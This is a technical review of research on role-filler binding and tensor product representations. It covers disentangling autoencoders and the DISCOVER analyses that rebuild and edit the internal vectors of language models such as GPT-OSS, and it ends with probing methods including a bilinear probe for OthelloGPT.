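In the published examples from CLEVR, swapping colour, size or material between two objects works well, but swapping position causes problems. On dSprites, changing a shape's orientation slightly distorts it. A model trained on dSprites without any squares in the right half of the picture drew one there correctly, though this is an example without a score. Lengthening the code from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised the overlap on dSprites from 94.8% to 98.4%, but doubling the length again added only 0.2 points.

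For scenes with several objects, the researchers combined ArSyD with Slot Attention, a method that separates a picture into objects. The combined model could edit one object at a time, but it often redrew a region larger than the object, which could cover a neighbouring one.

ArSyD's designers must know the number of factors in advance. They note that a face could be described by the shape of its nose or, at a finer level, by the angles of the nose's outline, and the data do not determine which level to use.

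### An HRR autoencoder without pairs

Velasquez Olivera and colleagues removed the need for pairs. Their encoder outputs a vector z of 512 numbers. The model unbinds, quantises, rebinds and decodes z as the Soft TPR autoencoder does, but with circular convolution in place of the outer product. It uses nine frozen random role vectors, which the researchers call symbol vectors, and a codebook of 512 entries. A small denoising network cleans up each filler before the model finds the nearest codebook entry.

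The loss has a reconstruction term, the usual two codebook terms, and structural regularisers that push vectors towards the mean, variance and length HRR theory assumes.

The researchers designed one regulariser each for z, the fillers and the codebook. They set the weight of the z regulariser to zero because forcing z to look more like a proper HRR tended to worsen disentanglement. Sun and colleagues saw something similar when they penalised departures from an exact TPR more heavily. In other trials, freezing the codebook, training the role vectors or removing the denoising network either did not help or made results worse.

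### What the capacity bound explains

Velasquez Olivera and colleagues also offer a theory of why their model separates factors. It begins with a limit on how much information about the picture x the rebuilt code ẑ can hold:

I(x; ẑ) ≤ min( m · (d/2) · log(1 + 1/m), m · log k )

Here m is the number of roles, d the length of the code and k the size of the codebook. The first term treats unbinding as a noisy channel, and the second counts the choices that the codebook allows. For m = 10, d = 1,000 and k = 512, and with logarithms to base 2:

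- The channel term is 10 × 500 × log₂(1.1), or about 688 bits.
- The codebook term is 10 × log₂(512) = 90 bits.

A larger codebook would raise the 90-bit limit, but a longer code would not. Adding roles mainly divides the same capacity among noisier read-outs, because the channel term grows little and levels off at about 721 bits for d = 1,000.

The derivation of the channel term assumes that the role vectors are random, which a trained model need not satisfy. The vectors are frozen before training, so the crosstalk is predictable and the encoder can learn to compensate for it. The codebook term does not depend on that assumption.

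The paper argues that the bound discourages a model from storing the same information in two roles. With the paper's settings, the limits are about 350 and 81 bits, but specifying one of the 480,000 images in 3D Shapes takes only 19 bits. Even with the 81-bit limit, the model could store all of this information four times, and three of its nine roles could hold all six factors. At most, the bound keeps the model from putting everything into one or two roles.

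The second part of the theory is a proof that the noise in different read-outs becomes nearly independent as d grows. The encoder can then adjust one role with little effect on the others. This plausibly helps training, but the near-independence holds equally well if every role mixes several factors, so it does not avoid the impossibility result for unsupervised disentanglement. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues call their account partial and leave the link to identifiability (whether the data determine the factors at all) for future work.

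### Scores, noise and swaps

The main measure was InfoM, which uses mutual information to score how far each part of a code is about a single factor. As with Soft TPRs, the researchers computed it on the codebook indices, after unbinding. The comparison covered 3D Shapes, a version of MPI3D with complex real objects, and two sets of rendered scenes from Nvidia. The figures are means over five seeds:

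| Model | 3D Shapes | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | MPI3D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| QLAE | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| HRR autoencoder | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

The first two models are variational autoencoders, and the other baselines quantise their codes. The HRR autoencoder has the best mean, but its lead over QLAE is small, and QLAE is ahead on MPI3D. Even on 3D Shapes, where the lead is widest, the 95% confidence intervals of the two models overlap. On DCI, the HRR autoencoder scores 0.88, 0.58, 0.68 and 0.55 on the four datasets, in the order of the table, and only VQ-VAE on Falcor3D does better, with 0.63. (The DCI scores of the two variational autoencoders differ between the article's main table and its appendix, so they are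 best left aside.)

All the models used the same convolutional layers, but the HRR autoencoder's long code gave it about 15.4 million parameters, compared with 14.9 million for the others. The researchers attribute its cleaner edits partly to binding, since QLAE also quantises its code but does not bind. But QLAE also lacks the long filler vectors and the denoising network. Testing a slot version of the HRR autoencoder, identical except for the binding convolution, would isolate the effect of binding.

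For the noise test, they added Gaussian noise to the codes at 0.01 to 100 times the signal's power and measured the quality of the decoded pictures. The HRR autoencoder and VQ-VAE did much better than the rest, and the gap between them was small on most datasets. VQ-VAE does not bind anything, so the robustness must come mostly from the codebook, which fits the earlier argument about noise that is equally strong in every direction.

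The swap examples exchange one filler at a time between two pictures. In the published images, the HRR autoencoder usually changes a single factor, while QLAE sometimes also rotates the object. When the researchers replaced the fillers one after another until the first picture became the second, QLAE and β-VAE produced a light blue wall that was in neither picture, and the HRR autoencoder did not. The researchers selected these images from each model's best run and did not score the swaps, although they could have used metrics like those of Korchemnyi and colleagues.

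One limitation that Velasquez Olivera and colleagues list is that they left out Tripod, a strong successor to QLAE, because they could not reproduce it reliably. They also gave every model fewer spare latent units than earlier studies did, because unbinding gets worse as roles are added. They trained on every combination of factors, so it is unknown whether the model can handle new combinations.

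### Compared with Soft TPR

| | Soft TPR autoencoder | ArSyD | HRR autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Pairs, with the changed factor labelled | Pairs, with the changed factor labelled | None |
| Length of the code | 512 | 1,024 | 512 |
| Length of each filler | 32 | 1,024 | 512 |
| Fillers | Learned codebook, shared by all roles | Frozen list for each factor | Learned codebook, shared by all roles |
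| Read-out from the decoder's code | Exact | Noisy, not used in training | Noisy, then denoised and quantised |
| Main measures | Disentanglement scores, use in other tasks | Reconstruction, effects of edits | Disentanglement scores, noise |

The Soft TPR autoencoder on 3D Shapes recovers its fillers exactly from a code of the same length as the HRR autoencoder's, even though convolution is supposed to save space. This is possible because its fillers are short. Ten fillers of 32 numbers need 320 dimensions, whereas nine fillers of 512 numbers would need 4,608 for exact recovery. Short fillers are enough for a flat list of factors, since 32 numbers can easily distinguish a few dozen colours and shapes. Convolution has a real advantage only when a whole structure has to become a filler, which neither ArSyD nor the HRR autoencoder tests.

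None of the three papers compares its model with either of the others. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues cite ArSyD but did not run it, and they do not mention Soft TPR. Comparing the published numbers is risky because the models were trained and tested under different conditions. On 3D Shapes, Soft TPR's DCI of 0.926 is above the HRR autoencoder's 0.88, but Soft TPR was trained with labelled pairs. Without the paired losses, Soft TPR scored 0.225 on MPI3D, against 0.55 for the HRR autoencoder. However, the two models used different versions of that dataset, and Soft TPR's settings had been chosen for training with pairs. The gap on MPI3D is still large enough to justify a direct test, preferably one that swaps the outer product and circular convolution within a single model.

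### Recursive binding on a fixed budget

Pence, Yamada and Singh (2026) study nested structures in *Recursive Binding on a Budget*. They say a TPR would need about 3 × 10¹⁰ numbers to store 1,000 parse trees of depth five. That figure assumes a vector of 128 numbers for every role. If the left and right roles have vectors of two numbers each, as in Legendre and colleagues' construction, one such tree takes 8,064 numbers. A thousand trees, with a separate role for each tree, take about eight million, which is still a lot but about four thousand times less than the paper's figure.

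Orthogonal Subspace Carving represents a filler by p vectors of length d. A chain of roles, such as "subject of sentence 5", determines k mutually orthogonal directions, which a program can regenerate from the role names when needed. The method binds the filler to these roles by removing each vector's components along those directions, rescaling the vectors to length 1 and taking the outer product of all p. The result has dᵖ numbers. Binding at a deeper position in a tree removes more directions but does not require more memory.

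The removed parts are lost, so unbinding is impossible. One can only test whether a particular filler is in a particular role, by binding the two and taking the dot product of the result with the memory. The expected score for a stored pair is 1, and N − 1 other pairs with unrelated fillers add random noise with a standard deviation of √((N − 1)/dᵖ). To find an unknown filler, one has to test every filler in the list. Pence and colleagues consider this a small loss, since noisy read-outs need a search through a list anyway.

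With d = 200 and p = 2, the memory has 40,000 numbers, and for 1,000 stored pairs it returned the right filler 99.77% of the time. The best of 14 vector symbolic architectures, with vectors of 4,096 numbers, was right 13.18% of the time. The comparison counts the list of fillers as storage, so the new method needs about a ninth of the space, because each filler takes 400 numbers instead of 4,096. Pence and colleagues acknowledge that the older methods are slightly more efficient if only the memory itself is counted. The new method also worked as part of trained networks that assign labels from very large sets, with results similar to those of three older binding methods.

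Factors are harder to read out of a code when one filler appears in two roles. The noise formula does not cover this case because it assumes unrelated fillers, and the main capacity tests used a different filler for every pair. If the roles' directions are random, the codes for a red floor and a red wall have a dot product of about (1 − k/d)ᵖ. With d = 200, p = 2 and one direction removed (k = 1), the dot product is 0.99, so the two codes would be almost indistinguishable in a crowded memory. Removing half the directions would lower it to 0.25.

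## Role and filler structure found in ordinary trained networks

Most neural networks have no built-in binding step, but McCoy and colleagues expect many of them to develop role-filler codes during training. They test this with a method called DISCOVER (from "dissecting compositionality in vector representations"). The method rebuilds a trained network's vectors from role and filler vectors, then checks whether the network still gives correct answers using the rebuilt vectors.

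### Rebuilding a network's vectors

One of their examples is a recurrent network that reverses lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. Its encoder turns the list into a vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder writes the reversed list from that vector alone. The analysis has four steps:

1. Freeze the trained network and record its vector for each list.
2. Choose a role scheme. If the roles are positions from the left, Q M Z becomes the pairs Q/first, M/second and Z/third.
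3. Fit a linearly transformed TPR, W vec(TPR) + b, to the recorded vectors by minimising the mean squared error. Only the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b change.
4. On new lists, give the decoder the fitted vector instead of the encoder's own, and count how often it writes the whole list correctly.

That proportion is the approximation accuracy. The decoder gets no further training, so it succeeds only if the fitted vectors preserve the properties of the real ones that it relies on.

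A TPR may fail to fit a network's encodings because it is much more constrained than the network. For example, if the roles are positions from the left, the fitted vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z. A nonlinear encoder need not satisfy such equations.

A linear probe, which Zhang and McCoy show how to derive from a fitted TPR, reads one property out of a vector, whereas DISCOVER is meant to reconstruct the whole vector. But a fit can pass the behavioural test without achieving that. In Zhang and McCoy's small recurrent networks, the decoders were right 99.97% of the time with fitted vectors that explained 94% of the variance in the real ones. For simple sentences, the fits explained more than 60% of the variance in three large language models, compared with more than 90% in three embedding models, which developers train specifically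 to summarise a text in one vector. High approximation accuracy therefore shows that the fit has captured what the decoder uses, which may be much less than the vector contains.

### Origins in recurrent networks

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) introduced the method as "tensor product decomposition networks" in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*. They trained recurrent networks to read lists of one to six digits and reproduce them. For networks that read and wrote from left to right, roles that combined a digit's position from the left with its position from the right gave an accuracy above 0.99. Positions from the left alone gave 0.87, and those from the right alone gave 0.11. Networks with tree-shaped encoders and decoders matched only a scheme based on positions in the tree. No scheme fitted the networks that worked in both directions, which had also learned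 the task less well.

The scores depended heavily on the task. When the networks had to sort the digits, which made the original order irrelevant, a "bag-of-words" scheme that gives every digit the same role scored 0.89, close to the best score of 0.92. The same scheme scored 0.00 on copying, reversing and interleaving.

McCoy and colleagues fitted TPRs to four sentence encoders of the time. On real sentences, a bag of words did nearly as well as any structured scheme in most tests. Structure helped more in judging whether one sentence follows from another. For one tree-structured encoder, a classifier gave the same answer on real and fitted vectors for 76% of examples with tree roles and 58% with a bag of words. The researchers suspected that training had done little to make the encoders store word order.

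*Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to learn a role scheme instead of guessing one. A small added recurrent network reads the input and gives each word a weighted mixture of 50 learned role vectors, with a penalty that favours a single role per word. The network under study translated artificial commands from the SCAN dataset into actions. "Jump opposite left", for example, means turn left twice and then jump. With learned roles, the fitted vectors produced the right actions 94.83% of the time, compared with 44.00% for the best hand-written scheme.

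The learned roles were interpretable, and Soulos and colleagues wrote rules that correctly predicted every role in 98.7% of test commands. One role occurred only with the word "and", and another only in commands containing "after", so the decoder could use them to determine how many subcommands there were and in which order to perform them. The researchers also introduced constituent surgery, which edits one part of a vector and leaves the rest unchanged. Subtracting the role-filler pair for "opposite" and adding the pair for "around" usually made the network act as if the command had been "jump around left". Sentence encoders again showed no clear sign of compositional structure.

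### Lists of letters

In 2026, McCoy and colleagues extended the method to more kinds of network, starting with lists of one to six letters. They compared five role schemes, shown here for the list Q M Z C:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Right-to-left | 4th from last | 3rd from last | 2nd from last | last |
| Bidirectional | 1st of 4 | 2nd of 4 | 3rd of 4 | 4th of 4 |
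| Neighbours | between start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and end |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

The networks learned to copy a list of letters, reverse it or interleave it, which means taking letters alternately from the two ends (Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z). The researchers used four architectures: a plain feedforward network, a recurrent network, a transformer and a "bottleneck" transformer. An ordinary transformer's decoder can use a separate vector for every letter, and the researchers fitted each of these vectors with just one role-filler pair. These fits are little help in understanding how a single vector holds several pairs. The researchers therefore designed the bottleneck version so that its decoder can use only the vector at the first letter, which has to represent the whole list.

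The five schemes required 600 fits, with ten copies of each network for each task. Bidirectional roles worked almost perfectly throughout. Their lowest average accuracy was 0.973, for bottleneck transformers that reversed lists, and every other combination of architecture and task averaged above 0.99. As expected, left-to-right roles generally did better for copying and right-to-left roles for reversing. Bag-of-words roles failed on all three tasks but worked reasonably well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically.

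The neighbour scheme did worse than the bidirectional scheme in every case, even though it has 729 roles and the bidirectional scheme has only 21. The success of bidirectional roles therefore does not come simply from giving the fit more parameters. Neighbour roles cannot tell some lists apart, such as AABAAA and AAABAA, but McCoy and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

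### The vector at the full stop

Each layer of a large language model produces one vector per token, not one per sentence, and in the models studied here each vector can draw only on that token and earlier ones. The full stop is the first token that can draw on a whole sentence, and earlier studies had found sentence-level information there. McCoy and colleagues therefore analysed the vectors of full stops from five layers of each of seven open-weight models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b.

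To check that these vectors hold the preceding text, they first trained separate decoders to reproduce it word for word. The decoders were always right on sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". They typically reproduced more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns, and more than half of a set of complex sentences with relative clauses, passives and conjunctions.

The researchers then gave the same decoders fitted vectors. For the simple sentences, three roles (subject, verb and object) were enough for perfect accuracy in all seven models. This is less demanding than it sounds, because the 80 nouns and 16 verbs make only 176 role-filler pairs, and every pair appeared many times in the fit's training data. For lists, bidirectional roles did about as well as the real vectors. A scheme in which each noun's role was the word before it did substantially worse, even though it had 301 roles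 and the bidirectional scheme had only 12.

Bidirectional roles also performed better than grammatical roles on the complex sentences. To test whether this was because the decoders had to write out the words in order, McCoy and colleagues trained new decoders to produce a grammatical analysis instead. Bidirectional roles still performed better, so the full stop seems to store mainly word order.

These results look much better than the 2018 results for sentence encoders, but the tests were different. Most of the 2018 tasks, such as rating film reviews, can be done fairly well without word order, whereas reproducing a sentence word for word requires it. The improvement may therefore come partly from the models and partly from the change in tests.

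The researchers acknowledge that the language model itself may not use the information that a newly trained decoder extracted from these vectors.

### GPT-OSS on six tasks

To close this gap, McCoy and colleagues made GPT-OSS-20b itself run on fitted vectors. They chose six tasks from areas that people have traditionally described with symbols:

| Task | Example | Correct answer | GPT-OSS's own accuracy |
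|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 | above 0.96 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. | 0.76 |
| Code execution | A function that puts Q at the front of a list, applied to S, M, V | Q, S, M, V | above 0.96 |
| Passive sentences | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. | 0.94 |
| Present tense | The economists stopped the polite tourists. | The economists stop the polite tourists. | above 0.96 |
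| Questions | The professor would visit the musician. | Would the professor visit the musician? | above 0.96 |

The instructions and worked examples kept their original vectors, since they were the same in every prompt. Fitted vectors replaced the originals for every later token in the prompt, in all 25 layers. GPT-OSS then generated its answer as usual. It still had to do the multiplication or form the passive itself, so the experiment tests how the model represents its input, not how it calculates.

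Some role schemes assumed that each token's vector contains only that token, while others assumed that it also contains all the earlier tokens. The schemes also differed in whether they used positions in the text or positions specific to the task, such as "adjective modifying the object" or "second letter in the list x". In the richest scheme, a role combines the position of the earlier word with the position of the token whose vector contains it. For example, the vector for "poet" in "The spy helped the poet" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, as held by the object noun". This lets an adjective such as "tall" affect the noun it describes differently from other nouns in the sentence.

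This richest scheme was the most accurate on all six tasks and came within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's normal performance on each, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Schemes with one pair per token did worse, which is evidence that the model's vectors combine several pairs. On the three language tasks, however, positions in the text did nearly as well as grammatical positions, so accuracy alone does not show that the model relies on grammar there.

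### Editing one part of a representation

Replacing whole vectors does not show that their parts have separate effects. For that, McCoy and colleagues used constituent surgery, including edits that move a word from one role to another. Take the present-tense task with the input "The economists stopped the polite tourists". To move "polite" from the object to the subject, one subtracts its old pair from the model's vector h and adds the new one:

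h′ = h + W vec(f(r_new − r_old)ᵀ)

Here f is the filler vector for "polite", r_old is the role of object adjective and r_new is the role of subject adjective. For example, if "polite" is (1, 2), the old role is (1, 0) and the new role is (1, 1), then the difference between the roles is (0, 1), and its outer product with the filler has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 2). W converts this matrix into a change to the model's own vector, usually affecting every number in it. The bias b and the pairs for the other words cancel out. Any part of h that the TPR failed to fit stays the same.

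GPT-OSS should now answer "The polite economists stop the tourists". Editing a single vector isn't enough, because the role scheme implies that many tokens' vectors encode where "polite" belongs. So the researchers changed every vector, in every layer, that the scheme predicted would differ. Edits that moved an adjective this way succeeded 98.0% of the time.

They tried 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks, with 100 examples of each, and the average accuracy was 0.903. Some of the results were:

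| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Change which function a line of code calls | 0.95 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 0.950 |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 0.958 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 0.892 |

Moving a relative clause is a demanding test, since it involves many pairs and can require a verb to change from singular to plural.

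When the researchers edited only the target word's vectors, changing its filler worked almost as well as before, but changing its role worked much less well. GPT-OSS therefore seems to keep a word's identity mostly at that word and spread information about structure over the tokens that follow. The edits could not have worked by altering built-in position vectors, because GPT-OSS has none and handles position inside the attention calculation.

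A further control tested whether the edits changed only a word's linear position. In both "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", moving "popular" to modify "librarian" shifts it from fifth to eighth place, but the grammatical change is different. If only word order mattered, the edit computed for one sentence would work on the other. In the present-tense task, each edit always worked on its own sentence and never on the other. The separation was weaker with relative clauses, where a mismatched edit still worked 61% of the time in the worst case. The model's representations probably combine grammatical structure with linear position.

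### Shared fillers or one code per pair

None of this rules out atomic pair codes, since one can subtract and add atomic pairs just as easily. A good fit doesn't rule them out either, because the fitted TPR is often large enough to approximate them. In the letter experiments, 26 letters and 21 bidirectional roles make 546 pairs, and the TPR had 400 numbers before W compressed it. McCoy and colleagues confirmed the problem by building an encoder with a random, unrelated vector for every pair and showing that DISCOVER fitted it well.

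They solved this by hiding some letter-position pairs from the fit. For instance, the TPR's training examples never had A in first place or B in second, although the network itself had trained on such lists. The fit then had to predict the vector for A in first place from A in other places and other letters in first place, which is possible only if the network combines letters and positions in a regular way.

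They compared the results with a deliberately generous baseline. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the hidden pairs are A in first place, C in third and D in fourth. Even if the codes for those pairs are useless, a decoder might place M, Q and W correctly, work out that A, C and D are left over, and guess their order. It would be right one time in six, because three letters have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders. For n hidden pairs, the baseline is 1/n!. This is 100% for one hidden pair, which makes the test uninformative, but it falls to 50% for two, 17% for three, 4% for four and less than 1% for five.

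Almost every network beat the baseline when enough pairs were hidden. Among the letter networks, the only exception was the ordinary transformer that interleaved lists. In all seven language models, the fits to full-stop vectors generalised well for both lists and sentences, apart from some cases in the earliest layer. For GPT-OSS, the fits generalised well on five of the six tasks. The artificial encoder with unrelated pair vectors failed completely, as expected.

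The fit to the full-stop vectors passed only after McCoy and colleagues added a penalty that pushes whole dimensions of the filler and role vectors towards zero. This leaves the TPR less room to give each pair its own code. With five hidden pairs, trial fits to three language models scored 0.00 without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it. In trials with two hidden pairs, most fits to the letter networks and to GPT-OSS's tasks did well without it. The penalty cannot create regularity that the network lacks, so its effect on the full-stop vectors shows that an unrestricted fit can easily miss regularity that is there.

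Arithmetic was the exception for GPT-OSS. In the same trials, the penalty raised accuracy from 0.08 to only 0.43, below the 0.50 baseline. That baseline is too low for arithmetic, because swapping two numbers that are multiplied together does not change the answer.

This result may mean that GPT-OSS has separate codes for the same digit in different places, or it may be due to the small number of fillers. The test hid three of the ten digits in each place, leaving seven to show how that place transforms a digit. If the digits' vectors vary in more than seven independent directions, seven examples cannot determine the other three. Repeating the test with a larger range of numbers would help distinguish these explanations.

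### When fitted vectors are easier to read

McCoy and colleagues cite as evidence for limitivism a result from GPT-OSS's middle layer on the complex sentences, where fitted vectors gave an accuracy of 0.96 and real ones gave 0.71. Fitted vectors also did better than real ones in other models, often by a large margin.

The fit receives the correct words and roles, and it estimates each pair's contribution from many sentences, so anything peculiar to one sentence tends to average out. An accuracy of 0.96 therefore does not mean that GPT-OSS's own vector stores 96% of such sentences in readable form.

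The decoder reproduced sentences better without the part of the real vector that the fit leaves out, even though it could have learned to use that part during training. For this task, the leftover part seems to act mostly as interference. It may still help GPT-OSS predict what comes next. One could test this by swapping the leftover parts of two sentences' vectors and measuring whether GPT-OSS's predictions get worse.

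### What a good fit leaves open

McCoy and colleagues supplied the role schemes themselves. For GPT-OSS they wrote a parser for each task, which worked out a fair amount of the structure before any fitting began. In arithmetic, a digit's role recorded whether the digit was negative and which operators came before it. Ordinary conversation has no such ready-made parser. Soulos and colleagues showed that a network can learn the roles instead, but they tested this only on short artificial commands. The 2026 experiments deliberately did not use learned roles, so that researchers could study how networks represent structure without also having to discover which structure is present.

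Even a very accurate role scheme may make distinctions that the network does not. Suppose a network uses only positions from the left. A bidirectional scheme can fit it perfectly by giving the same vector to "1st of 3", "1st of 4" and every other first place. The success of bidirectional roles therefore shows that they are sufficient, not that the network distinguishes all of them. One could remove distinctions until the accuracy drops, but McCoy and colleagues leave this for future work. They also used the same list of role-filler pairs for all 25 layers of GPT-OSS, although different layers probably store different parts of it.

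A good fit also does not identify the binding method, for the reasons given earlier. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) instead found a subspace of roughly two to five dimensions, divided into cells that each stand for one combination of an entity's index and a relation's index. Moving a model's vector into another cell changed the attribute that the model predicted. This description may be compatible with a TPR, which could treat each cell as a role, but a successful TPR fit would not by itself reveal the grid of cells. Results also depend on which part of the vector is examined. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) could read roles almost perfectly from the full vectors of three language models, but did worse than a random control in a small subspace whose contents translate readily into words.

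Finally, DISCOVER does not explain how a network produces these vectors. McCoy and colleagues compare themselves to a biologist who describes a complete feather without studying how feathers grow. They do not suggest that ordinary networks compute outer products of role and filler vectors. Soulos and colleagues proposed studying how the code develops as a recurrent network reads each word, for example by comparing the network's vector after "jump right" with its vector after "jump right twice". How the structure arises during training is a separate open question.

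### Compositional codes and new combinations

People's ability to combine familiar ideas is some of the strongest evidence for symbolic theories of the mind, as Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* Many studies, including the "hedgehog" experiment described earlier, have found that neural networks handle new combinations badly, although one might expect networks with role-filler codes to share this ability.

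McCoy and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that there need be no contradiction. Word2vec, a method from 2013, learns a vector for each word from the contexts it appears in. In a well-known example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the one for "queen". (Later work has questioned how well such sums hold up, but the argument needs only the possibility.) The model is a table with one row per word, and any regularity among the rows comes from training, not from the design. If "queen" never appeared in the training text, its row would not move to the place that the sum predicts, even if the rest of the table were perfectly regular.

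A network might likewise have regular codes for all the combinations it was trained on and poor ones for the rest. The hidden-pair test cannot detect this, because it hides pairs only from the fit, and the network has already trained on them. However, networks that compute their vectors are more complicated than a table, so it is unclear how far the comparison holds.

An experiment could test this by also leaving the pairs out of the network's training data. The network would see "hedgehog" only as a subject during training, and a TPR fitted to its vectors would predict the vector for a sentence with "hedgehog" as the object. If the network fails on that sentence but succeeds when its decoder is given the predicted vector, the encoder caused the failure and the decoder can already handle the new combination. If it still fails with the predicted vector, and the prediction is accurate, the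 decoder is at least partly the cause.

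## Whether linear directions are pieces of bound codes

McCoy and colleagues rebuild a network's whole vector from roles and fillers. Most interpretability researchers look for something simpler, a single direction for each concept. If networks do hold role-filler codes, such a direction could still be a separate item in an unstructured collection, or it could be one piece of a code and share parts with other pieces.

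### Two ways to find directions

A linear probe predicts an answer from a network's vector h using only weighted sums. It has one list of weights for each possible answer, scores each answer by taking the dot product of its weights with h and adding a constant, and picks the answer with the highest score. If the probe learns to identify the subject of a sentence, its weights for "doctor" form a direction for doctor-as-subject.

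A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labels. Its encoder calculates a long list of feature strengths z from h and sets most of them to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where each d is a learned direction. The SAEs that Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, trained on the language model GPT-2 Small describe each vector of 768 numbers with 64 active features out of 16,384. Researchers usually work out what a feature means by looking at the texts that activate it most.

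Both methods produce a list of directions but do not show how those directions relate to each other. In 2024, Wattenberg and Viégas called for research on relational composition, their term for how networks might combine feature vectors to represent relationships. They considered a vector that represents an ordered pair (x, y) as Ax + By, where A and B are fixed matrices and the same m concepts can occur in either position. An SAE would find 2m features, because each concept would appear in two versions, one multiplied by A and one by B. They called these versions "echo" features.

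A linearly transformed TPR would produce the same repeated features, since it multiplies each filler by a matrix specific to its role. Red-on-the-floor and red-on-the-wall would be listed as separate features, with nothing to show that they are related.

If a network can combine any two of its m features by multiplication, the number of possible directions grows to m². A thousand features could give a million combinations, many of them too rare for an SAE to find. Wattenberg and Viégas point to an existing catalogue with a somewhat similar pattern. It has one feature for prepositions in scientific and statistical texts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. They saw this as a reason for hope, because a way to factor such entries would make catalogues smaller and easier to understand. At the time, they considered the evidence for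 tensor-like binding in real networks mixed, with some positive signs from recurrent networks and mostly negative results for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

Both accounts predict a direction for every pair, so finding these directions doesn't decide between the two. The accounts differ on whether the directions for the 30 colour-place pairs in 3D Shapes can be built from 13 shared vectors.

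### The direction that reads and the direction that writes

Zhang and McCoy show how to calculate a linear probe from a fitted TPR, h = W vec(T) + b, without training one:

1. Subtract b and multiply by W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, to recover T. (The pseudoinverse is the closest substitute for an inverse when a matrix has none.)
2. Multiply T by the unbinding vector uⱼ to get the filler of role j.
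3. Take the dot product of that filler with every filler vector in the list.

Every step is linear, so all three collapse into one matrix of probe weights,

W_probe = F(uⱼᵀ ⊗ I)W⁺

where the rows of F are the filler vectors. The constant is −W_probe b.

In the earlier example of a room with a red floor and a blue wall, T has the rows (4, 3) and (3, 1). We leave out W and b here. Unbinding the floor gives (1, 2). If we scale the colour vectors to length 1, red scores 2.24 and blue scores 1.58, so the probe correctly outputs red. Apart from the scaling, the weights that produce red's score form a grid with the rows (1, −1) and (2, −2), which is the outer product of red with the floor's unbinding vector. A researcher who had trained the probe in the usual way might report that grid as "the red-floor direction" without noticing that it has two factors.

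The direction that writes a red floor into the code differs from the reading direction. It is red times the floor's *role* vector, with the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0). The two directions point the same way only if the floor's role vector is at right angles to the others. If someone adds the reading direction to make the floor redder, the floor's read-out gains twice red, but the wall's loses red because the unbinding vectors for floor and wall have a dot product of −1.

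Several studies have found that the best direction for predicting a model's behaviour is not the best one for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that echo features could cause this, since a probe may pick up one copy of a concept while the network relies more on another. Overlapping role vectors would also cause it.

### A role-filler probe for a board game

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. OthelloGPT is a transformer trained on 20 million game transcripts to predict which moves are legal next. Its input is only a list of moves, such as D3 and E3, but earlier researchers had found the state of the board in its vectors. Linear probes could read that state well once researchers labeled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white.

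Each square has three possible states, counting empty, so the linear probes use 192 directions. OthelloGPT's vectors have 512 numbers, which makes 98,304 parameters. Lee and colleagues replaced these probes with a single probe in the form of a TPR, with squares as roles and states as fillers. A learned linear map M turns h into a small grid B, and the score for state c on square s is

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

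The probe is called bilinear because its score is linear in the square's vector and in the state's vector separately. It had 56,582 parameters, with 52 numbers for each square and two for each state, and it matched the linear probes' accuracy of 99%. A variant that splits each square's role into a row and a column had 65,670 parameters and was also nearly perfect.

When each square's role vector has 64 numbers, the bilinear probe only rearranges the linear probes. Each role vector can then be one-hot, which gives each square its own row of B, and M can store that square's directions in the corresponding place. Lee and colleagues confirmed that the directions implied by a probe of this size match the separately trained linear probes almost exactly. With 56 numbers per square, the match was still close, although the probe could no longer give each square its own row.

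Adding the same amount to all three scores changes nothing, so two differences are enough to represent three states. Linear probes could also use two directions per square, which would take 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 parameters. The bilinear probe with 52 numbers per square uses about 14% fewer parameters than that, rather than the 42% fewer suggested by the published comparison.

### How much the smaller probe proves

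A set of directions can be compressible without having roles and fillers. To test for this, Lee and colleagues compressed the 192 directions with a singular value decomposition, which finds the closest approximation that uses only k independent directions. At k = 80, the approximation had about as many parameters as the bilinear probe, but its accuracy was only 85%. Reaching 99% required k = 120 and about 50% more parameters than the bilinear probe. Lee and colleagues concluded that the bilinear probe had found structure beyond low rank.

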